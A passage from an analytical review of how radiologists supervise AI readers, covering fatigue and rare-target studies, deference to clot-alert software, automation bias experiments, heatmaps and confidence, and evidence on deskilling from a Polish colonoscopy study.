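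Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, dealt with this by joining batches that a reader had gone through without a break of 20 minutes or more. They followed readers for up to 200 cases, which took most of them over two hours. They counted cancers that came to light in the three years after screening, so they could estimate how many the readers had missed. The share of cancers detected did not fall. The share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th case, and reading time fell from 74 to 55 seconds per case. Both fell for both readers even when they read the cases in opposite orders, so the order of the cases can't explain the change.

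In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues review, detected cancers did fall by about 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%. Both countries' results fit a shift towards a stricter threshold, like the one in the laboratory. English readers may miss fewer additional cancers as a result because they recall women on such slight signs that a stricter threshold mostly removes false alarms.

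These results make it unlikely that radiologists' attention collapses after half an hour of reading films. They are also evidence against enforcing a break every half hour, since the English readers recalled more women again after each break. But the readers were searching for cancer themselves, without an AI verdict. About one woman in 100 had cancer, which made cancers three or four times as common as the AI's misses in the example above. CO-OPS is therefore a good test of whether long reading sessions reduce detection, but only an indirect test of whether people can supervise an AI reader.

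*Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainees who worked for more than ten hours at a stretch. In 2% of cases from the last two hours, the final interpretation differed from the trainee's in a way that could affect the patient, compared with 1% of earlier cases. A study of 2.9 million examinations also found more major discrepancies with longer shifts and heavier workloads. These findings don't conflict with the mammogram results, which covered only two hours of reading.

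### When targets are rare

The prevalence effect seems a more serious problem for radiologists who check AI readings. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They could look at each image for as long as they liked, so they did not miss targets because the targets had disappeared.

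Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this on radiologists at work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening list, where about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed an average of 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

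The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and had no list of patients to get through. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real. That is reasonable, but interruptions and time pressure could also have been worse there. A comparison that varies only prevalence is hard to arrange, because radiologists would notice at once if half their screening patients had cancer.

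The main evidence on the other side comes from David Gur and colleagues, who varied disease prevalence in a laboratory and found that radiologists' AUC did not change. But AUC does not depend on a reader's threshold for reporting disease, and Gur's team reanalysed the data and found that confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence. Readers can therefore have the same AUC but miss more disease when it is rare, because they want stronger evidence before they report it. The shift may also depend on expertise. In *Hip fracture or not*, experts became more cautious when fractures were rare, while non-experts became more likely to report one.

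Some of this caution is sensible. In the example, a "normal" mark from the AI reduces the chance of a finding from 5% to about 0.3%, so a radiologist should want more evidence before disagreeing. But a radiologist who requires more evidence will catch fewer of the AI's misses than their unaided accuracy would predict. These experiments varied how common the target was, not how an AI had marked the image, so we can only infer that a "normal" mark has the same effect.

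### Five years of clot alerts and seven batches of drafts

Bainbridge wrote that operators would not monitor a system effectively once it had worked acceptably for a long time. She cited no study for this, and complacency is hard to study because it requires recording how people use the same system for years. The longest such record in medicine comes from CT scans, not chest X-rays.

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied a hospital system that introduced software to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Eight sites adopted it between 2019 and 2022. The data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, but only 62,915 scans and 187 radiologists are from the period with AI. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan up the queue and shows an orange alert with a heat map of the suspicious area.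 Scans without an alert get a grey indicator and keep their place.

On average, a radiologist agreed with 97% of the software's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negatives more readily, but a gap like this would appear even if nobody saw the software's output. Suppose two readers each catch 90% of clots and raise false alarms on 2% of clear scans, their errors are independent, and one scan in ten has a clot. The second reader would agree with 97% of the first's negatives but only 75% of the positives, because clots are rare enough that a few false alarms make up a large share of the positives.

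Radiologists rejected about 30% of the software's positive results in the first year and about 12% by the second year, after which the rate was roughly stable. They may have learned that the alerts were usually right, or simply started to defer to them.

If the radiologists had become complacent, they should also have diagnosed fewer clots on scans without an alert, which include the ones the software missed. They diagnosed a clot on 2 to 3% of these scans throughout. This is the best sign in the data that they kept looking, but it is not conclusive, because the rate fell for the typical radiologist even though the average held steady. The radiologists had also nearly always opened the scan before an alert arrived, so they had less chance to rely on the software than someone who starts from a finished draft.

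Fatigue doesn't seem to explain much of the agreement. Radiologists rejected 18.5% of positives on day shifts and 15.4% on night shifts, a difference that could easily be chance.

Radiologists working from AI drafts of chest film reports showed a similar trend over a much shorter period. In *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, the trial that Applied Radiology covered, five radiologists read 756 chest films in seven successive batches. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, their reading time fell from 25.8 seconds a film to 19.3, and the share of drafts they accepted without edits rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. They accepted 68.9% of drafts on normal films and 52.6% on abnormal ones, so they were not approving everything.

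The 25% drop in reading time is weak evidence of complacency, because the English mammogram readers sped up by the same proportion over 200 cases without AI. The rise in unedited drafts is stronger evidence, but it amounts to about one film in 18. The researchers cautioned that accepting more drafts did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports.

*Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* (2026) has a better comparison for speed. At one Beijing hospital, the average time to draft a chest CT report fell from 9.2 minutes to 8.5 in the first year with AI and 6.6 in the second. Drafting times for other CT scans, which had no AI, barely changed, so the radiologists were not just getting faster at everything. At a second hospital, which had only a year of data, drafting time did not change significantly. The study measured time and not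 accuracy, so the radiologists could have been using the AI more skilfully or checking it less.

### Learning or deference

The fall in rejections isn't enough to answer the question, as an invented example shows. Suppose the clot software raises 100 alerts, 90 of them correct, and radiologists reject 30 in the first year and 12 later.

| | First year | Later, if they learned | Later, if they deferred more |
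|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts rejected (of 90) | 22 | 4 | 9 |
| False alerts rejected (of 10) | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| All alerts rejected | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong final decisions | 24 | 6 | 16 |

Radiologists who learned to tell correct alerts from false ones would stop rejecting the correct ones and still catch the false ones. If they only deferred to the software more often, they would reject fewer of both. They would reject 12 alerts in total either way. Their accuracy would also improve in both cases, because the software is usually right, so better average results would not show that they were still checking. The number of false alerts they accept would distinguish the two cases, since it would rise from two to seven if they deferred and stay at two if they learned.

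Radiologists had little chance to learn from later scans, because only 3.8% of patients in the AI period had a second scan within 30 days. Among those whose alert the radiologist had rejected, 31% had a clot on the second scan that both the radiologist and the software found. These cases could have taught radiologists that they had been wrong to reject an alert, but some of the clots may have been new, and the percentages imply only about 26 such patients in the whole hospital system. Radiologists could also have learned in other ways, such as by looking again at the spot on the heat map and seeing a clot they had missed.

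Neither explanation fits another result very well. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found almost the same agreement with positive results, 83% to 85%, among radiologists who had read a handful of scans and those who had read about a thousand. If radiologists had changed because they got used to the software, those who used it most should have changed most. The similar rates suggest that something changed for the whole department at once, such as the software itself or a shared expectation that radiologists should follow the alerts. The developer did improve the interface during the study, although the core functions stayed the same.

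The number of diagnoses also raises a doubt. If the software flagged the same share of scans throughout, a fall in rejections from 30% to 12% would add about 19 clot diagnoses per 1,000 scans. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues saw no discernible change in the diagnosis rate, but it varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, which could have hidden a rise of that size. The software may also have raised fewer of the alerts that radiologists would have rejected anyway.

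To separate learning from deference, researchers would need to know which alerts were right. An expert panel could judge a sample of scans with alerts from each year, without seeing the software's output or the radiologist's decision. Those judgments would provide real numbers for the table. The panel should also judge some of the scans without alerts to see whether radiologists had started to overlook the software's misses. It would help to follow the same radiologists throughout and record every change to the software.

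Viewing records could help too. A radiologist who has learned when the software is reliable should spend less time on easy scans but still take time over doubtful ones, while a complacent radiologist would probably hurry through both. The clot study's records show when radiologists opened and signed each scan, and whether they hovered over the software's image of the suspected clot. Those who hovered for about a quarter of alerts agreed with the software most often, 91% of the time, compared with 81% for both those who hovered least and those who hovered most. The radiologists who seldom hovered were probably relying on their own reading instead of trusting the software too much.

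### Alarms for the AI's misses

Bainbridge wanted an automatic alarm to do the monitoring, with "alarms on alarms" if necessary. An AI reader is already an alarm for disease, so an alarm for its misses would have to be something like a second AI reader. In the example, the first reader marks 7,625 films normal, 25 of them wrongly. Suppose a second reader with the same sensitivity and specificity, and independent errors, checks those films. It would catch about 24 of the 25 misses and raise 1,520 false alarms. The radiologist would then look closely at 1,544 films, of which one in 64 would contain a miss, instead of one in 305.

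That is a real improvement, but it is the best case, because two programs trained on similar films will tend to miss the same nodules. If the second program caught only half the misses, about one alarm in 120 would be right, and 12 or 13 misses would have no alarm.

Bainbridge's worry that nobody would notice a failed alarm applies only partly here. A radiologist would soon notice if a program that flags a fifth of films stopped flagging any, but would be much less likely to notice if it got worse at finding nodules, because even before that its 24 useful alarms were mixed in with 1,520 false ones.

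### Planting extra targets

Another common suggestion is to make the signals less rare by planting some. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested this against double reading. In the standard arrangement, two volunteers searched each image and a third person settled disagreements. In the new one, only one volunteer searched each image, and the volunteers used the time saved to search extra images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The volunteers knew about the extra images and found out after each one whether they had been right.

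The volunteers detected more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they got better at telling targets from other things. In the first experiment, where the target was a letter T, they took 23 seconds to decide that an image was empty, compared with 13.5 seconds in the standard arrangement. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial. The volunteers were not radiologists, and even the more realistic images were only blurred discs on a noisy background, so experts might respond differently.

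Short bursts of images in which targets are common have done somewhat better. In an experiment on baggage X-rays that Chen and Howe describe, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues inserted blocks of 40 images, half of them with a target, and told people how they had done. Between these blocks, where targets were rare, misses no longer rose, but false alarms did. Two later studies, one of airport screeners and one of staff who read cervical smears, found that bursts also helped people tell targets from non-targets. But the effect seems to wear off within a few dozen images, so a radiologist would need several bursts a day.

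The extra targets also have to resemble the real ones. When Wolfe's team made a water bottle the common target, people missed just as many guns. If the same is true of radiologists, the enlarged hearts and fluid collections they see every day may do little to keep them alert for a small nodule.

Bainbridge accepted that planting signals might help with vigilance but thought it would be a mistake to plant computer failures, because the operator would stop trusting the computer. The arithmetic supports her concern. To raise the AI's misses from one film in 400 to one in 20, a hospital would have to add, to every 10,000 films, 500 with findings that the software appears to have missed. Its apparent sensitivity would then fall from 95% to 47.5%, or 475 of 1,000 findings. A radiologist who judged the software by experience would be right to distrust it, and would then give too little weight to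 its real output.

Telling radiologists immediately after each planted failure that it was planted might protect their trust in the AI. The experiments on planted targets can't show whether this works, because none of them included AI readings. A hospital could also plant films with disease and show no AI output on them. Radiologists would then see disease more often without the software looking worse, and the films could also serve as test cases. But radiologists might search those films carefully and still only glance at the ones the AI marked normal.

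## Catching the AI's rare errors

To recover from an AI error, a radiologist has to notice that a reading is wrong and override it. Overriding it is less work than taking over a plant, since the radiologist only has to write something different from the AI's "normal" in the report. Noticing the error is harder, because a radiologist usually gets no sign that the AI has misread a film, whereas the second mate on the cruise ship at least knew that something was wrong.

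### Misses, false alarms and failing obviously

Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously" because an automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault, which keeps the readings steady and hides the fault until it is beyond control. Errors by an AI that reads chest X-rays can be just as hard to notice, although the AI isn't controlling a process.

Some errors are obvious, such as returning no result. Labelling surgical staples as haemorrhage is also obvious to a radiologist who knows about the operation. A false alarm where a rib crosses a vessel is more convincing, because the crossing can look like a nodule, but the AI's mark shows the radiologist where to look.

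A miss, by contrast, is hard to notice because the software returns the same "normal" for a film with a missed nodule as for a healthy one. A partial remedy is to show how close the film came to the threshold. If the software marks films at a score of 10 or more, a 9 may deserve a longer look than a 0, but a radiologist who sees only "normal" can't tell them apart.

### Planted errors

Researchers who study how people handle AI errors usually make the errors common, since a reader might otherwise go through hundreds of images before seeing one. In early experiments, researchers also invented the errors.

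In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. A purported AI suggested a category for each. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were correct 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%.

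Nobody read these mammograms without a suggestion, so we can't tell how many the radiologists would have got wrong anyway. Correct suggestions probably also helped them reach the 80%. The fall from 80% to 20% therefore overstates the harm, perhaps by a lot.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-ray cases, each with a suggested diagnosis. Two of the suggestions were wrong. Human experts had written all of them, but some participants were told that they came from an AI and others that they came from an experienced radiologist. The label made no difference to the accuracy of the final diagnoses, although radiologists rated the suggestions as worse when they thought an AI had made them, so radiologists who express doubts about AI may follow it just as often.

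Of the 138 radiologists, 39 (28%) got both misleading cases right, 38 (28%) got both wrong, and 61 got one right and one wrong. Two cases are too few to support Gaube and colleagues' conclusion that some people are consistently susceptible to bad advice. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of getting each case right, we would expect about 35, 35 and 69. The results are close enough to this that susceptibility may not be a stable trait, and none of the characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured predicted it.

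This experiment had no unaided readings either, but *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) included them. Five radiologists read the same 90 chest films four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI, and the other three had a sham AI that was wrong on 12 films.

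On the four cancer films that the sham AI labeled normal, the radiologists missed an estimated 2.7% of cancers without AI and 21 to 33% with it. On the eight healthy films that it labeled abnormal, they raised false alarms 51% of the time without AI and 81 to 86% with it. The same people read the same films each time, so the AI's wrong output probably caused the difference. The exact figures are uncertain, though. Five radiologists read the four cancer films in each session, which gives only 20 readings, so a single reading changes the miss rate by five percentage points.

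These errors were unusual because the radiologists almost never missed the four cancers when reading without AI, whereas real software tends to miss lesions that are hard to see. The experiment shows that a wrong "normal" can make radiologists miss a cancer they would otherwise have caught, but the cancers real software misses are probably harder for them to catch even without AI.

### Errors made by real software

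Later experiments used errors that software had actually made. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, bulges in brain arteries, on 20 MR scans. Commercial software had placed at least one false mark on half the scans. The radiologists read each scan with and without the marks, at least four weeks apart.

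Without AI, the three least experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings that there was no aneurysm at the spot the AI would falsely mark. With the marks, they were certain in only 7, and they recommended follow-up MRI 21 times instead of 9. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings with or without the marks. The marks also helped the least experienced readers find real aneurysms, raising their sensitivity from 69% to 100%. But the selected scans contained no known AI misses, so we can't tell whether the most experienced readers would have caught such misses. Many readers assumed that the makers had tuned the software for high sensitivity, and showed little concern about what it might miss.

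Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, studied 94 radiographers and radiography students using a much weaker AI. It had done well on its own test images but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations of arms and hands from a hospital. Participants read each examination before seeing the AI's answer. When the answer was wrong, the group's accuracy fell from 62% to 58%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The students' accuracy fell further, from 59% to 49%. When the AI was right, the group's accuracy rose from 49% to 63%. Each person saw only three examinations, and many used a phone.

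The best evidence on AI misses comes from mammograms. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten experienced readers from Britain's breast screening programme, who read 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with commercial AI software. Taib and colleagues chose the cases so that the software missed a cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in 14. On the cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software.

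In an older mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, which Bernstein and colleagues describe, 46% of readers who worked without software recognised the cancers that the software missed, compared with 21% of those who saw its output. In both studies, readers with the software caught about half as many of its misses as readers without it.

False alarms had the opposite effect on Taib and colleagues' readers, whose specificity rose from 21% to 39% on healthy cases that the software had wrongly marked. In one such case, shown in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious unaided, but only two did with AI. The software had placed three marks on it, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and these low scores may have reassured the readers.

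Another possible explanation for both results is that the readers became more reluctant to recall women in the second round. They would then have found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms, whatever the software showed. The unaided round always came first, so the study can't rule this out. Taib and colleagues, whom Hall (2026) quotes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, point to reduced search effort instead. On the missed cancers, the readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without, a drop of only 6%, which seems too small to explain most of the lost cancers.

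### From frequent errors to rare ones

The table compares how each experiment produced its errors and how common they were.

| Experiment | Images | Source of the errors | Images with wrong output | Unaided readings for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Mammograms | Invented | 30% | No |
| Gaube and colleagues | Chest films | Written by experts | 25% | No |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Chest films | Invented | 13% | Yes |
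| Kim and colleagues | MR scans | Commercial software | 50% | Yes |
| Rainey and colleagues | Arm and hand films | Weak research software | 43% | Yes |
| Taib and colleagues | Mammograms | Commercial software | 47% | Yes |

These false-alarm rates aren't so far from those in practice. In the British trial of chest films, 43% of the alarms were false, and Kim and colleagues note that false alarms outnumber correct ones when a disease is rare enough. The beginners' trouble with false marks could therefore carry over to ordinary work.

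Misses are far rarer in practice than in the experiments that included them, and it isn't clear whether radiologists at work catch a larger or smaller share of them. People who see many errors have reason to trust the AI less, and trust among Rainey and colleagues' participants fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale. Radiologists whose software is nearly always right have less reason for doubt, so they might catch an even smaller share of its misses. But the participants knew that no patient depended on them, and they may have searched less carefully than they would at work. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) seems right to conclude that existing studies don't establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is.

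Even if radiologists become much less likely to catch each finding the AI misses, the effect on the total may be small. The invented AI reader marks 90 of 100 findings and misses 10. Suppose a radiologist reading unaided finds 80 of those 90 and 7 of the other 10, for a total of 87. With the AI's marks, the radiologist finds 87 of the 90 but only 4 of the 10 unmarked ones, roughly the drop that Taib and colleagues saw. The total is 91, still better than the radiologist's 87 alone. If the radiologist had kept finding 7 of the 10, the total would have been 94. The AI alone finds 90, so the drop in attention reduces the combination's lead over the AI from four findings to one.

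### Errors that both make

If the radiologist and the AI both miss a nodule, their readings agree, so nobody has a reason to look again. Only outside evidence, such as a CT scan or a later film, will reveal the nodule.

These errors tend to occur on films with subtle findings. A faint nodule behind the heart barely changes the image, so it is hard for both the radiologist and the software to detect. Many AI readers were also trained on labels taken from radiologists' reports. If the radiologist missed a nodule, the film counted as normal in training, and the software may have learned to make the same mistake.

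Radiologists and AI often make different errors. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2020), radiologists had missed 8 of 65 nodules and masses on chest films, and the AI found 7 of those 8. Rainey and colleagues' participants, before they saw any AI output, did better on the examinations that the AI got wrong than on those it got right. That AI did poorly on images that differed from its test set, and the difference presumably had little to do with how hard the images were for people. People have the best chance of catching errors of this sort.

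Radiologists and the AI may share more errors than studies show, because many studies use experts' readings of the same films as the correct answers. If no expert can see a nodule on the film, the study counts it as absent.

Seeing the AI's output can also lead readers to repeat its errors. In Taib and colleagues' study, readers missed about 29% of the cancers the software had missed when they worked unaided, and about 61% after seeing its output. *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers* describes a physician who found a cancer on a chest film but changed the answer after the software missed it. The risk is probably greatest on films that the radiologist would have read correctly but without confidence. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, wrong advice made a large difference on two films with disease in well-known blind spots, behind the heart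 and at the top of the lungs.

### Confidence as a guide to overriding

If radiologists felt less sure whenever they were wrong, they could use their confidence to decide when to defer to the AI. Confidence is somewhat informative, since Gaube and colleagues' participants were more confident in the diagnoses they got right, but it seems to be least reliable on hard films. The ynet article *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Gueta, 2026, in Hebrew) describes a study in which 28 radiologists and 50 other medical staff looked for tumours on bone X-rays. On the hardest cases, participants were right about 37% of the time but about 80% confident.

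A reader's confidence also offers limited protection against a wrong mark. When a false mark made Kim and colleagues' readers more suspicious of a spot, they had usually been certain, without AI, that it was clear, though such readings were also the most common to begin with. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on a 2026 study by Song and colleagues, in which ten readers read 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions from ChatGPT models. Greater expertise was associated with 46% lower odds of accepting a wrong suggestion, but greater confidence with only 20% lower odds.

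Even a radiologist whose confidence is perfectly calibrated needs to compare it with the AI's accuracy before deciding whether to override. Suppose a radiologist is 80% sure and is right on 80% of such films, while the AI is right on 95% of them. If their errors are independent, the radiologist alone is right on 4% of the films (0.80 × 0.05), and the AI alone is right on 19% (0.20 × 0.95). The AI is therefore right in 19 of every 23 disagreements, so the radiologist should defer to it despite feeling fairly sure, unless something about the film suggests that the AI has failed.

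The AI's confidence could supply that information. Dratsch suggests in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* that software should show the probability of each output. Song and colleagues found that good use of the AI's suggestions was much more likely when the model was confident. But a confident model can still be badly wrong. Rainey and colleagues' AI was 99.3% confident in its wrong answer on one examination that showed disease. General chatbots have had similar trouble. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes an August 2026 test that rewarded confidence only when it was justified. The best of 16 models scored 758 out of 2,000 points, and radiologists scored 989.

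Radiologists must also pay attention to the AI's confidence level. Prinster and Mahmood (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, found no evidence that it affected doctors' confidence in their own diagnoses of chest X-rays. This may be because the high and low levels differed only slightly. Healthcare in Europe's *Too much trust in AI?* reports that high confidence meant 80 to 94% and low confidence meant 65 to 79%, so even the low scores were not an obvious warning.

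### Marks and explanations

A mark or heatmap shows the radiologist what the AI reacted to. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested heatmaps with 113 American radiologists who looked for lung lesions on 50 chest films. About half saw only the AI's score, while the rest also saw a heatmap of the areas behind it. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heatmap. The AI alone reached 82.2%.

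However, the radiologists caught fewer of the AI's errors with the heatmap. They overruled 51% of its wrong readings, down from 58% without the heatmap, and 18% of its correct readings, down from 28%. The heatmap seems to have made them agree with the AI more in general, which helps when the AI is mostly right.

The same experiment is somewhat encouraging about misses. The published figures imply that the AI missed two of the seven lesions and raised three false alarms. Both groups of radiologists detected 90.4% of the lesions on average, so they must have found at least two-thirds of what the AI missed. But this detection rate came with many false alarms. The radiologists reported a lesion on about a third of the healthy films with the score alone and on nearly a quarter with the heatmap. Radiologists with a full worklist could hardly send that many healthy people for CT scans.

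Heatmaps did much better in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, an experiment by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues. They showed six breast radiologists an AI's recommendations, 30% of which they had shifted by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed the altered advice in 36% of cases when they saw it before deciding, but in only 18% when a heatmap came with it. However, the heatmap session came last, and if the heatmaps still reflected the AI's original output, they would have clashed with the altered advice, giving the radiologists a clue that a real error would not provide.

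Bernstein and colleagues report that boxes around suspicious areas reduced misses from 33% to 21% on the cancers that the sham AI had called normal. These films had no boxes, so any benefit must have been indirect. The researchers suggest that boxes on other films saved attention for the unmarked ones. This is possible, but the difference amounts to two or three readings out of 20, and the session with boxes was also the last.

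Other results are less favourable. Prinster and Mahmood found that doctors trusted advice more when it highlighted part of the image than when it cited similar past cases, whether or not the advice was right. In Rainey and colleagues' experiment, participants' accuracy on examinations with disease fell from 63% to 59% after they saw a heatmap. Marks on the image seem useful for judging a specific alarm, but there is little reason to expect them to reveal disease the AI missed.

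Explanations in words can be even more persuasive. In Song and colleagues' study, better-written rationales raised the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 71%. Four of five readers accepted a wrong tumour diagnosis that came with a convincing account of the scan. The form of the explanation may matter too. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment in which step-by-step reasoning led to the best results, while a list of possible diagnoses made readers more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Perhaps the steps helped because they gave readers something to check.

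### Reading first, and pressure to agree

Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's output did little to protect Pesapane and colleagues' radiologists from altered advice. They moved towards it in 34% of cases when they had decided first, compared with 36% when they had not. The radiologists in the knee MRI study, however, rarely gave up a correct answer when the AI was wrong. They were answering a yes-or-no question, and it may be easier to move one category on a scale than to reverse an answer. But they also rejected most of the AI's useful corrections, so reading first may just make people keep their answers, whether right or wrong.

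Having radiologists read the X-ray before they see the AI's reading has another advantage, which doesn't depend on willpower. If the software then points out any difference between the two readings, radiologists don't have to notice for themselves that the AI has failed to report something. They still have to decide which reading is right.

Some of the pressure to agree with the AI is legal. Two of Kim and colleagues' readers said they would feel obliged to follow up on AI marks for legal reasons, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Bernstein and colleagues tested this by telling radiologists in one session that the hospital would delete the AI's results. The false-alarm rate on the wrongly marked films was 80.5%, compared with 86% when the radiologists believed the results would be kept, a difference of about two readings out of 40. Deleting the results would also destroy the evidence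 a hospital needs to find out how often the AI is wrong.

A radiologist can also overrule the AI in the report and still act on its advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw wrong AI estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the correct BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's management to fit the AI's estimate. If the experiment had recorded only the category, these cases would have counted as successful overrides.

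Training might help radiologists resist wrong output, but it does not guarantee that they will. Sánchez cites a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice from a model. An editorial that Hall quotes recommends that each hospital regularly test its software on its own patients, because even experienced radiologists who are used to good performance may miss a change after an update.

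According to AuntMinnie, Taib and colleagues would rather have vendors set thresholds that minimise misses, since readers can dismiss false alarms. They also want vendors to do this without adding marks. Cases with four or more marks took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none. With the same software, these aims conflict, because a lower threshold produces more marks. The case for lowering it also depends on the readers' experience. Taib and colleagues' readers had a median of 14 years' experience, while the beginners in the aneurysm study often took false marks seriously.

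## Whether reading skill declines with AI use

In the aneurysm study, the most experienced readers were the least affected by false marks, and they presumably gained much of that experience without AI. Radiologists who work with AI every day may lose some of this skill, and those who train with it may never develop it. Bainbridge expected both problems in automated plants. The best-known medical evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, and there is very little on chest films.

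### What a drop in unaided performance can mean

Suppose a radiologist found 80 of 100 nodules before the hospital bought an AI reader. Two years later, on a day when the software is down, the same radiologist finds only 70 of 100 similar nodules. This could be deskilling, which means losing a skill through lack of practice. Or the radiologist may be as capable as before but search less carefully, having got used to waiting for the AI's marks. A trainee who has always worked with AI might also find 70, but that wouldn't be deskilling, because the trainee was never able to find 80.

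The score of 70 can't tell us which of these has happened. Other observations could help:

| | Deskilling | Skill never acquired | Less effort without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier unaided results | Better | No better | Better |
| Results when trying as hard as possible | Still poor | Still poor | Recover at once |
| Likely remedy | Practice | Teaching and practice | A reason to search carefully |

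The radiologist might also have started to require stronger evidence before reporting a nodule. That would increase misses but reduce false alarms, so a test has to count both.

Eye tracking could help explain why a radiologist misses nodules. If they no longer look at the nodules they miss, they are probably searching less. If they look at the nodules but don't report them, they may have become worse at recognising them. Searching less could also be a decline in skill, because searching a film thoroughly takes skill.

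### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after AI came into routine use, counting only the 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI. The rate for the 19 endoscopists fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

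This was an observational study, though some accounts call it a randomised trial. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial in which the AI was switched on or off according to the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared the days without AI with the period before the trial began, and patients were not randomly assigned to those periods.

The detection rate also depends on how many patients have adenomas. Suppose 40% of the earlier patients had one, and the endoscopists found it in 71% of those patients. If only 31.5% of the later patients had one, the rate would have dropped as much as it did even if the endoscopists were just as skilled as before.

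The patients may have changed, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, up from 795. The additional patients may have been at lower risk, or the endoscopists may have been more rushed. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel and did not know why 37% of the patients had come.

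On days with AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without AI a few months earlier. Randomised trials suggest that AI raises the rate by about 8 percentage points, so deskilling could explain the drop only if the endoscopists had become worse by more than AI could make up for. A change in the patients or the pace of work would be a simpler explanation for the low rates on days both with and without AI.

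Some of the drop may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to fall back because they were partly due to luck. In the published counts, the rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6% at the centre where it had been highest, but only from 21.7% to 20.9% where it had been lowest. Similarly, it fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 male ones.

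Even if AI did cause the drop, the endoscopists probably hadn't lost skill through lack of practice. They averaged almost 28 years' experience and still performed about 47% of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in so short a time. They use this argument to rule out other trends, but it also counts against deskilling. They explain the drop by arguing that people who rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible without it, which is closer to a loss of effort than a loss of skill.

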